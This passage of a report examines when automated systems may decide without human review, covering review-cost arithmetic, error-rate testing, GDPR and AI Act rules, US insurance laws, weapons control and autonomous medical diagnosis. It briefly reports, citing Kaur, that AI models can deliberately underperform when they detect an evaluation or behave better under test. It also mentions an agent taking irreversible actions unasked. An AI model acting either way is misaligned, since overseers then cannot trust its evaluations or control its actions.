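Let L be $50,000, f be 0.5% and r be $40. The results for 10,000 cases depend on how good the machine and the doctor are:

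| Machine's error rate | Share of errors caught | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Gain per case before the cost of review | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 120 | 49 | $355 | Yes |
| 0.5% | 60% | 30 | 50 | −$99 | No |
| 2% | 20% | 40 | 49 | −$45 | No |

With a doctor who catches 60% of errors, review is worthwhile as long as the machine errs in more than about 0.96% of cases. The $40 fee barely affects this threshold. Even if review were free, it would do more harm than good below 0.83%, because a very accurate machine leaves the doctor few errors to catch and thousands of correct outputs to overturn by mistake. The clinic would gain more from making doctors more reluctant to overturn the machine than from lowering the fee, perhaps by asking a second doctor to confirm each change. If that cut f, the share of correct outputs that doctors overturn, to 0.1%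 at no extra cost and with as many errors caught, review would be worthwhile down to an error rate of about 0.3%.

Real reviewers may be much worse than this one. In Chanda and colleagues' skin disease study, doctors caught about a third of the system's errors and went wrong in about a tenth of the cases it got right. At those rates, review would be worthwhile only if the machine erred in at least about 24% of cases. The comparison is rough because those doctors were answering difficult questions with the system's help, not checking routine renewals.

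The formula also treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful. Suppose the machine's errors are all dangerous renewals, while the doctor's are all needless refusals, each costing the patient $5,000 in extra appointments and missed doses. Review then gains about $125 a case, so it is worthwhile even when the machine errs only 0.5% of the time.

A machine can be unsafe even when reviewing its decisions isn't worthwhile. With the doctor who catches only 20% of errors, review isn't worthwhile if the machine errs in less than 2.8% of cases. At 2.5%, the clinic would do better by this formula to remove the doctor, but the machine would still make 250 harmful decisions in every 10,000. If doctors working without the machine would make 100, the clinic should turn it off. The formula only compares the machine with and without a reviewer, so a clinic also has to compare both with people working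 alone.

An average error rate can hide cases that need a doctor. Suppose the machine errs in 0.5% of cases overall, but all its errors concern the tenth of patients who have kidney disease. Its error rate for them is 5%, and reviewing their prescriptions gains more than $1,200 a case, while reviewing the others gains nothing. The clinic should send patients with kidney disease to a doctor and let the machine renew prescriptions for the other patients.

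Even a reviewer who knows more than the machine is useless if nothing the reviewer says could change the decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that the value of consulting a person equals the average loss from sticking with the machine's choice after hearing the person's opinion. If the clinic renews when the probability is above 99%, and a pharmacist's opinion can only lower it from 99.9% to 99.5%, the clinic will renew even though the pharmacist knows something relevant.

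Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays with an AI classifier and five radiologists. Each radiologist looked for five conditions, giving 25 pairings of radiologist and condition. When missed disease and false alarms were treated as equally bad, the readings that most improved the prediction also tended to most improve the decision in all 25 pairings. The researchers then treated false alarms as five times as bad as missed disease, so the same readings had to meet a much higher bar to justify calling a scan positive. In 18 of the 25 pairings, no reading now had any estimated effect on which decision was best. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most, about 97% showed no such effect.

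A hospital with few reviewers should therefore give them the cases where their opinion could change the decision, which aren't always the ones where they are most likely to disagree with the machine. But Shah and colleagues assume that someone makes the best possible use of the reviewer's opinion, so they measure the most that review could achieve.

### How many tests are enough?

A clinic has to estimate its system's error rate by testing. If the system errs at rate e and the cases are independent, the probability of no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 3/n. After 300 cases without a serious error, for example, the clinic can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, meaning that a worse system would have had less than a 5% chance of making no serious errors in those cases. Drug-safety analysts use the same rule for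 side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that a side effect's absence from the trial doesn't show that the drug can't cause it.

In the worked example, the clinic could drop the 60% reviewer if it showed that the machine's error rate was below 0.96%. About 310 cases without an error would show this. But a machine that errs in 0.5% of cases, well below the limit, has only a 21% chance of passing that test. A test of 1,100 cases that allows up to five errors supports the same claim, and the same machine would pass it slightly more than half the time. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases, according to a formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026).

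The 3/n bound depends on where the cases come from. Three hundred renewals for the same 30 patients are not 300 independent tests. A random sample with no errors also proves little about patients with rare conditions. If one patient in 100 has failing kidneys, a sample of 300 contains about three of them, and three cases without an error can't rule out an error rate of 60% for that group. The clinic needs to apply the bound to each group it worries about, so it has to test more patients with failing kidneys than a random sample would include.

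A system's record under supervision can also mislead. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that if a reviewer was rejecting the bad outputs, a clean run is evidence about the reviewer, not the machine. This matters for any programme that reduces review in phases, as Utah's prescription pilot does. The clinic should judge the system on what it proposed before the doctor corrected it, and count every justified correction as an error.

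Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what clean results show about rare harms. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 tests and wants to know whether its system causes a harm at a worrying rate or at half that rate. If the worrying rate is below about 14 in a million, even a perfect result can't halve the odds that the system causes harm at that rate rather than the lower one. The system could easily pass every test at either rate, so a clean result is only weak evidence for the lower one.

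Harder tests can provide more evidence from fewer cases. Kaur's illustrative test brings out harmful behaviour in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so one clean result lowers the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of nine. Ordinary test questions would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 cases. A clinic can write cases meant to defeat its system, such as one where a pregnancy appears only in a scanned letter. A test that nearly every system fails is useless for this purpose because it doesn't separate safe systems from unsafe ones.

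Self-driving cars are the best-known example of the problem. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough before their release. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, a company would have to drive a car 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure follows from the 3/n rule, with each mile counted as a case.

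Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published safety data on more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 instead of about 58. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on those roads, and Waymo could gather it sooner than evidence about deaths because serious injuries are more common. But Waymo had to carry passengers to gather most of it. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the figures don't cover other roads, such as mountain passes.

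A developer that can't prove safety in advance can expand gradually, starting where mistakes do the least harm and counting the more common harms first. Waiting for proof also does harm. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues against demanding perfection. If human drivers kill 100 people a year in some city and machines would kill 90, ten more people die each year the city waits for a perfect machine. The same reasoning applies to a clinic with good evidence that its system, though flawed, is better than its doctors.

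### Proposed thresholds

Few organisations know their error and catch rates, so several writers have proposed simpler criteria. In *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, Dhar draws on 25 years of building prediction systems in fields such as finance and healthcare. His two criteria are how predictable the problem is and how serious the consequences of an error are.

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from MIT CISR, a research centre on information systems, draws on 30 interviews with executives at nine companies. It sorts decisions by ambiguity, which is lower when the data clearly determine the answer, and by risk, which includes how hard a mistake is to reverse. Companies can automate unambiguous, low-risk decisions. If a decision is unambiguous but risky, a machine may still make it if people set limits, monitor the machine and handle exceptions. One New Zealand,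 a telecommunications company, lets AI agents act for customers on this basis, with the rule that they must never get a price wrong. If a decision is both ambiguous and risky, people lead and the AI supports them.

Two other papers argue that AI should never be fully autonomous. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people rise as users give up control. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) define a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They reject any date after which full autonomy would become acceptable, because some of their arguments would always hold.

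The table applies each proposal, along with the risk tiers of Liu and Xu, to a system that renews lisinopril without a doctor's approval:

| Proposal | What it considers | When a machine may decide alone | Could it renew lisinopril alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhar | Predictability and cost of error | When the problem is predictable enough for what an error costs | Perhaps, for patients with recent normal blood tests |
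| MIT CISR | Ambiguity and risk | In routine decisions, and in risky but clear ones within set limits | Yes, if doctors monitor it and take the exceptions |
| Liu and Xu | Risk | In low-risk, routine work | No, unless renewal counts as low-risk |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Control given up by the user | At any level below full autonomy, with more caution at each step | Yes, if it can't write and run its own code |
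| Adewumi and colleagues | Who sets the objectives, and whether people oversee the system | When responsible people oversee it | Yes, if people set its objectives and oversee it |

The clearest disagreement is between MIT CISR and Liu and Xu. Both take risk into account, but only MIT CISR would let a machine make a risky decision because the right answer is clear. The worked example supports MIT CISR on this point, at least for very accurate machines. Liu and Xu's rule is safer when nobody has measured the machine's accuracy, or when people have mistaken an ambiguous decision for a clear one. Both proposals would have a person decide the case of the lymphoma patient whose policy covers whatever is "medically necessary", because that decision is both ambiguous and risky.

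The two "never" positions permit a good deal. On Mitchell and colleagues' five-level scale, software that only chooses between renewing and refusing would be at the second level, where a model's output determines which of two paths a program follows. Yet a wrong choice there could kill someone, while the worst mistake of an agent at the top level might be to ruin a spreadsheet. The scale measures how much an agent could do that nobody planned for, which is a serious concern as agents become more capable, but it isn't a guide to which individual decisions need a doctor's signature.

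### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula converts every harm to dollars and adds up the amounts. Ten patients who each lose $5,000 in wages therefore count the same as one who loses $50,000 worth of kidney function, although the clinic can repay the wages but can't restore the kidney. The formula also ignores the value of keeping options open. A clinic that waits for tomorrow's blood test can still renew the prescription then, but it can't take back a tablet the patient has swallowed. Accuracy scores can also overlook whether an action is reversible. *EEFA* (Pallikala and Hariprasad, 2026) describes a hypothetical email agent that completes 95% of its tasks but takes irreversible actions without asking, which would not lower its score. One remedy is to set a separate, higher threshold for actions that nobody can undo.

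Errors that happen together are another problem. Suppose two systems each handle 100,000 renewals a year and average 100 errors a year over a decade. One makes about 100 every year. The other makes none for nine years and then 1,000 in a few weeks, after a laboratory changes the units in which it reports kidney results. Both get the same score under the formula, but the second could overwhelm the local hospital, and any test in the first nine years would have found no errors. Doctors also make mistakes, but a thousand doctors are unlikely to all start making the same one at once. An advantage of shared errors is that a single repair fixes them all. A clinic can use this advantage by limiting how many decisions a system makes before someone checks a sample.

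Conditions can also change because of the system itself. Once renewals are automatic, some patients will stop visiting the doctor, so the system will have older blood tests and less information for them than it had for the patients in the original test. A system may also behave differently when it is being tested. Kaur notes that AI models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation, and a model that can recognise a test might equally behave better in it than in real use. For both reasons, a system that has met the threshold needs to keep meeting it on recent cases from ordinary work.

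Finally, the person who chooses L may not be the person who suffers the harm. MIT CISR defines high risk by its financial, operational or reputational impact. That is a natural definition for companies, but it could leave out a patient who never complains. In the first row of the worked example, review prevents $355 of harm per case and costs $40. If an insurer used the same figures for its refusals but entered only its own loss from a wrong decision, say $2,000 for handling an appeal, it would value the doctor's review at $14 a case, less than its cost, and cancel it. Patients would be worse off by $355 a case even though the insurer's arithmetic was correct. A regulator could prevent this by setting L itself after hearing from patients, or by making the insurer pay for the full harm of its mistakes.

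## Which decisions does the law already withhold from machines?

The main laws on automated decisions depend on what kind of decision it is, how seriously it affects someone, or how much a person was involved in it. None of them sets a maximum error rate, so a company can't comply just by proving that its system is accurate. Each approach leaves gaps, and the law sometimes allows decisions almost identical to the ones it stops.

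### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, lists three conditions: the decision must be about an individual, rest solely on automated processing, and have a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing someone credit is significant enough to meet the last condition, but recommending a film presumably isn't.

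A machine may still decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person reach a human being, give their side and contest the decision. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

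If the lymphoma patient lived in Ireland and her insurer's system refused to cover her treatment without anyone seeing the case, Article 22 would apply. The insurer would probably need her explicit consent, because the system had used her medical records. If she had consented, the system could still refuse her before a person saw the case, but she could then ask for a person to reconsider.

The word "solely" leaves the largest gap in Article 22, which doesn't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. Europe's data protection authorities try to narrow this gap with guidelines that require a reviewer who considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. A token gesture isn't enough, so the 1.2-second signatures at Cigna wouldn't count as human involvement.

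It is hard to find out what human reviewers do, because a refusal letter looks the same whether or not anyone opened the file. Drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and dismissed had to go to court in the Netherlands to find out. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's role had been little more than symbolic and treated the dismissals as automated decisions.

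### When a score is the decision

A company can also divide a decision so that no single organisation seems to have automated it. *SCHUFA case*, by the British law firm TLT, describes a woman, known in court as OQ, whose German bank refused her a loan because of a low credit score from SCHUFA, a credit reference agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to erase some of its data about her and to explain the score. SCHUFA told her the number and outlined its method, but it withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the banks made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she sued the state.

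The bank had made the decision about OQ but couldn't explain the score. SCHUFA, which could explain it, said it had decided nothing. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) saw that this would leave a "lacuna in legal protection".

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the CJEU held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Michalsons quotes the ruling. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, so a decision can be unlawful even if the person affected never objects.

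Under the ruling, who decides in practice matters more than who has the formal authority to decide. SCHUFA had no right to refuse anyone a loan, but its low scores led to refusals "in almost all cases". The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores tenants for landlords or job applicants for employers, if its customers nearly always follow the score.

The court didn't say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly." "Almost all cases" is a kind of agreement rate, so it can't show whether a bank's loan officers studied the files or opened none of them. The applicant needs an explanation from the scoring agency either way, so it seems right that the ruling doesn't depend on the difference. Oddly, an accurate score is more likely to count as a decision than a poor one, because officers would ignore the poor one more often. The ruling still doesn't cover a score that a lender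 treats as a minor factor.

The court sent OQ's case back to Wiesbaden to settle whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring. In February 2025, it ruled on a second case, in which an Austrian woman had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data, and that giving her a formula would not be enough.

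### Britain's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then changed its rules on automated decisions with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the UK version. Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to let a machine make a significant decision alone, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention.

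Under the act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

Suppose an employer receives 5,000 job applications and wants software to reject most of them. In France, it would have to show that automatic rejection was necessary for a contract or rely on the applicants' consent. Necessity is hard to show when people could read the applications, and applicants can hardly refuse consent. In Britain, the employer may now go ahead if it offers the safeguards and the software uses no sensitive data. The difference matters less for the lymphoma patient, because both countries restrict automatic decisions that use health records.

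There is a reasonable case for the British approach. Reviewers who see only the contested cases have more time for each, and the person who contests a decision may give them information the machine didn't have. But the approach works only for people who realise that a machine rejected them and have the energy to complain. Someone who has sent out 80 applications probably won't contest each rejection, and a mistake that affects thousands of applicants could go unnoticed.

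The EU may move partway in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a contract could justify an automated decision even if a person could have made it.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies AI systems by their use. An annex lists high-risk uses, including hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, pricing health insurance, policing and helping judges to apply the law. AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, can also be high-risk. A system on the annex's list may be exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people.

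Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely

Another article makes the organisation that uses the system give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

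None of this generally requires a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. An employer could let software reject applicants while a trained manager stayed on the loop, watching and able to intervene. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for the police and border authorities.

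Article 14 explicitly mentions automation bias, which is unusual for a law. But being aware of the bias gives little protection against it, as the trial with trained doctors in Pakistan showed. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, which is the kind of evidence Green asks for.

These duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment to the act came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products. Until the duties apply to hiring systems, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main EU-wide limit on machines rejecting job applicants without human involvement.

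### Refusals that only a clinician may make

American states have adopted narrower rules for health insurance. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues, may decide that a treatment isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances.

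Under SB 1120, software can still approve care, so an insurer can let approvals take effect at once and have a person decide every refusal. The law also bars the software from basing its advice only on data about groups of patients, and it lets state regulators inspect the tool.

Whether a clinician must decide the lymphoma patient's case depends on the wording of her policy. If it covers whatever is "medically necessary", a Californian insurer must have a clinician decide. If it covers only treatments on a list, the insurer can argue that the refusal does not involve medical necessity, and the system may issue the refusal without a clinician. A refusal denies her the same treatment under either policy. Robbins might defend this distinction as one between describing and evaluating, but it gives insurers a reason to write longer lists of exclusions.

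SB 1120 also does not protect many patients who get health coverage through large employers. These employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan, and federal law largely prevents states from regulating such plans.

Several other states passed similar laws in 2025, with important differences in wording:

- **Texas** prohibits reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly".
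- **Nebraska** says only that an algorithm can't be the "sole basis" for a refusal on grounds of medical necessity.
- **Maryland** prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care.
- **Arizona**, whose law took effect in the summer of 2026, requires a medical director to review each such refusal personally and use independent medical judgement.

Nebraska's wording has the same weakness as "solely" in the GDPR, because an insurer can comply by adding a doctor who nearly always agrees with the machine. Arizona's wording is better on this point because it requires a doctor to review each refusal, and signing a batch unread doesn't meet that requirement. Utah, by contrast, has waived some of its rules for its prescription pilot.

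In January 2026 the federal government expanded the use of AI by starting a trial called WISeR in six states. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people, but a licensed clinician must make any final refusal. Requiring human judgement doesn't remove the incentive to refuse, because the clinician works for a company that earns a share of the spending it prevents.

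### Meaningful human control of weapons

Weapons are the subject of the longest argument about keeping people in charge. Since 2013, campaigners and many governments have called for "meaningful human control" over the use of force, often without agreeing on what it means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave the phrase a philosophical definition with two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
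- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and must recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

In one hypothetical case, a drone circles an area and attacks military vehicles. Soldiers have been travelling in a civilian bus, so the commander adds the bus to the targets. By the next day the bus is carrying only civilians. If the drone recognises the bus but can't detect that the soldiers have gone, it fails the tracking condition, because it attacks even though the commander's reason for attacking no longer applies. The tracing condition also fails unless someone both understands this weakness and accepts responsibility for it.

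Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles could meet both if its crew understood it and used it only where no airliner would come near. An operator who approves targets every few seconds, without knowing how the software picked them, could fail both. This makes the definition better than simply requiring someone in the loop. The definition is also harder to enforce, because it is much easier for an inspector to check whether a weapon has an approval button than whether it responds to the right reasons.

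The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before use, and the department must test them under realistic conditions.

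The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. It exempts some from the senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. Much of the human judgement the directive requires goes into deciding whether to build and deploy the weapon. Even careful, well-informed people making that decision can't know whether a particular soldier will be trying to surrender two years later.

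### The UN talks in 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of experts, described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The draft counted a weapon as autonomous even if an operator had set the parameters for the target.

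The draft would have limited the kinds of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon could carry out alone. It also included measures to stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission and to let people deactivate it in time. These limits let people exercise control before an attack, when they still have time to think.

The group agreed on a final report on 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, its Dutch chair explained that day that a weapon still counts as autonomous under the definition if personnel choose only a category of targets and the weapon selects the objects within it. The chair distinguished this from a case where personnel have identified a particular formation to attack. So a commander who orders an attack on "tanks" leaves more of the decision to the machine than one who has found a column of tanks and orders an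 attack on it.

Reaching agreement on the report required concessions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting held the following week, records Brazil's delegate complaining that the report no longer mentioned the need for weapons to be reliable and predictable, and that its wording on prohibitions was weaker. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had brought major changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

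The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that goes further. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also worried that police forces and armed groups would get them.

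The ICRC would limit the objects that autonomous weapons may attack to those that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A tank is very likely to be a lawful target whenever the weapon reaches it, whereas a bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by the afternoon. The limit leaves the machine less to judge, although a tank's crew may still be trying to surrender.

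At the September meeting, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. In Russia's view, existing humanitarian law covers these weapons, and each state should choose its own form of human control. The delegate also argued that the weapons could reduce harm. Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that its references to human control added no new legal standard and didn't require constant direct control. India warned against stigmatising new technology. The American delegate praised the report's account of human judgement and asked for several more years of expert work, with voluntary exchanges about what states were doing.

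Brazil, Austria and New Zealand wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Singapore also hoped for binding rules but thought that a treaty without the states that have these weapons would hardly be effective. The objection is serious, but a treaty can affect countries that stay out of it. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, yet the ban helped make the mines much less common. It has also proved fragile, since several of Russia's neighbours decided to leave it in 2025.

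The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. A campaign group had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement, but the conference decides by consensus, so the opponents could block a mandate. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC said it regretted the outcome.

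No treaty specifically prohibits a weapon from choosing a human target on its own. Whoever uses such a weapon must still follow the general laws of war, including the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm.

### Three kinds of trigger

The rules differ most in what brings them into play:

| Rule | Trigger | What a person must do | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
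| GDPR Article 22 | Serious effect and no real human involvement | Take a real part in the decision or, under some exceptions, reconsider it on request | Decisions in which a person takes a real part |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | The same | Reconsider the decision on request | The same; most automatic decisions without sensitive data are also lawful |
| AI Act Article 14, from December 2027 | A use on the high-risk list, or in certain products | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | Uses that aren't listed; automatic decisions that someone can override |
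| California SB 1120 | Type of decision: denying, delaying or changing care as medically unnecessary | Make the decision after considering the patient's case | Approvals, exclusions in the policy and many employers' plans |
| Directive 3000.09 | A weapon that selects and engages targets alone | Approve the weapon in advance and use appropriate judgement | Some defensive weapons escape the senior review |

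A rule that depends on human involvement covers decisions that no legislator thought of. However, an organisation can avoid the rule by adding a person, and adding one who does nothing costs little. The Amsterdam court rejected this tactic in Uber's case, but only after the drivers had lost their work and appealed.

Judging decisions by severity is closer to what people care about, and it lets Article 22 cover a new kind of harm without an amendment. But the effect of a decision depends on the person. Losing a €10 phone contract is a nuisance to someone with another phone and a serious problem for someone who needs that phone to get work. A company that makes a million decisions can't examine each person's circumstances first, so it has to guess which decisions a court would consider serious.

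A rule is clearer when it names the type of decision it covers. An insurer in California knows that a clinician must decide whether care is medically necessary, and it can't avoid the rule by claiming that its software is accurate or that the refusal is minor. It can still try to avoid the rule by calling the treatment "not covered". Legislators could make that less useful by applying the rule to every refusal of treatment that a doctor has requested for a life-threatening illness, whatever reason the insurer gives. The lymphoma patient would then get a human decision under either policy, though clinicians would have to spend some time confirming that a treatment isn't on the list.

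## How has medicine handled the step from advice to independent decision?

The insurance laws determine who may refuse to pay for a treatment. Medical regulators deal with software earlier, when it suggests a diagnosis or chooses a drug. They have let a few systems act without a doctor's approval, and the amount of evidence they required first has varied widely from system to system.

### When advice counts as a medical device

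In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that diagnoses or treats disease. The maker of a new kind of device usually has to give the agency evidence that it is safe and effective before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software that meets all of these conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or a heart trace.
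- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The last condition matters most here. A program that advises a doctor not to renew a patient's lisinopril may be exempt if it shows the potassium result, the date of the test and the guideline's limit, because the doctor can check all three. If it shows only "refuse, 94% confidence", which gives the doctor nothing to check, it is probably a device.

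This test covers only what the software makes possible, so a program that explains its recommendations perfectly stays exempt even if every doctor who uses it signs without reading the explanation. The FDA could hardly make the test depend on whether doctors read it, since the agency regulates products and not the way doctors practise.

In 2022 the FDA issued guidance that interpreted the exemption narrowly. Software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options generally counted as a device, partly because people tend to rely too much on a single answer. The agency relaxed this in January 2026 and now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions still does not qualify, because the professional has no time to review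 its reasoning.

The change seems sensible for easy cases. If a patient's potassium is dangerously high, adding "renew" to the list of options doesn't make the doctor's decision any safer. But the software's maker is the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and the trials with planted errors showed how often doctors accept a wrong answer. The guidance also didn't change the statute, so the exemption still covers only software that advises professionals, not a system that deals directly with patients and acts before any professional has seen the case.

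### The first machine to diagnose alone

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system that could make a diagnosis without a doctor. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness. A member of staff at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. If it doesn't, it recommends another test in 12 months. The software gives no result if the photographs are too poor.

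IDx-DR analyses images, so it never qualified for the exemption, and its maker had to run a trial. Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues published the results in 2018. They recruited 900 adults at ten primary care sites, all with diabetes and none diagnosed with retinopathy. Clinic staff with a few hours of training took the photographs that the software analysed. Expert photographers then took wider, more detailed images of the same eyes, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded those images without knowing the software's result.

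The main analysis covered 819 people:

| | Software referred the patient | Software gave a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy (198 people) | 173 | 25 |
| Mild or no retinopathy (621 people) | 65 | 556 |

The software caught 87.4% of the people it should have referred and cleared 89.5% of the others. The researchers had set targets of 85% and 82.5% before the trial. With only 198 affected people in the sample, the true detection rate could still be a few percentage points below the target.

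The machine works alone and misses one case in eight, but the way it is used makes its mistakes less harmful. Retinopathy usually gets worse slowly, so next year's test may catch what this year's missed, and a person who gets a false alarm only has to see a specialist, who will find nothing wrong. The alternative to the machine is also often no exam at all. In a trial published in 2024, Risa Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI eye exam at their clinic or to a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group completed an exam within six months, but only 22% of the second group did, so most of the second group went unexamined in that time, however accurate the eye doctors were.

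The authorisation covers only adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The software doesn't look for glaucoma or other eye diseases that a specialist might notice, so a patient who hears "negative" may wrongly conclude that their eyes are healthy. The company took out malpractice insurance and accepted liability for the software's errors. Settling liability in advance like this can prevent a responsibility gap.

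Autonomous diagnosis has spread slowly since then. The FDA cleared two more systems for the same disease, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. In Europe, ChestLink gained approval in 2022 to report chest X-rays that show nothing abnormal, while radiologists read the rest. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, and nearly all of them assist a professional. The autonomous ones only sort patients, and a doctor still chooses the treatment. Utah plans to go further and let software authorise the treatment itself.

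### Renewals in Utah

Doctronic is a company that runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Its pilot depends on a Utah law that lets a state office temporarily suspend particular rules for one company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "Draft" in its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The service opened to patients in January 2026.

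The system may only renew a prescription that a licensed clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. It must keep to a fixed list of about 190 drugs, which leaves out controlled substances such as opioids. Lisinopril is on the list. A request goes through these steps:

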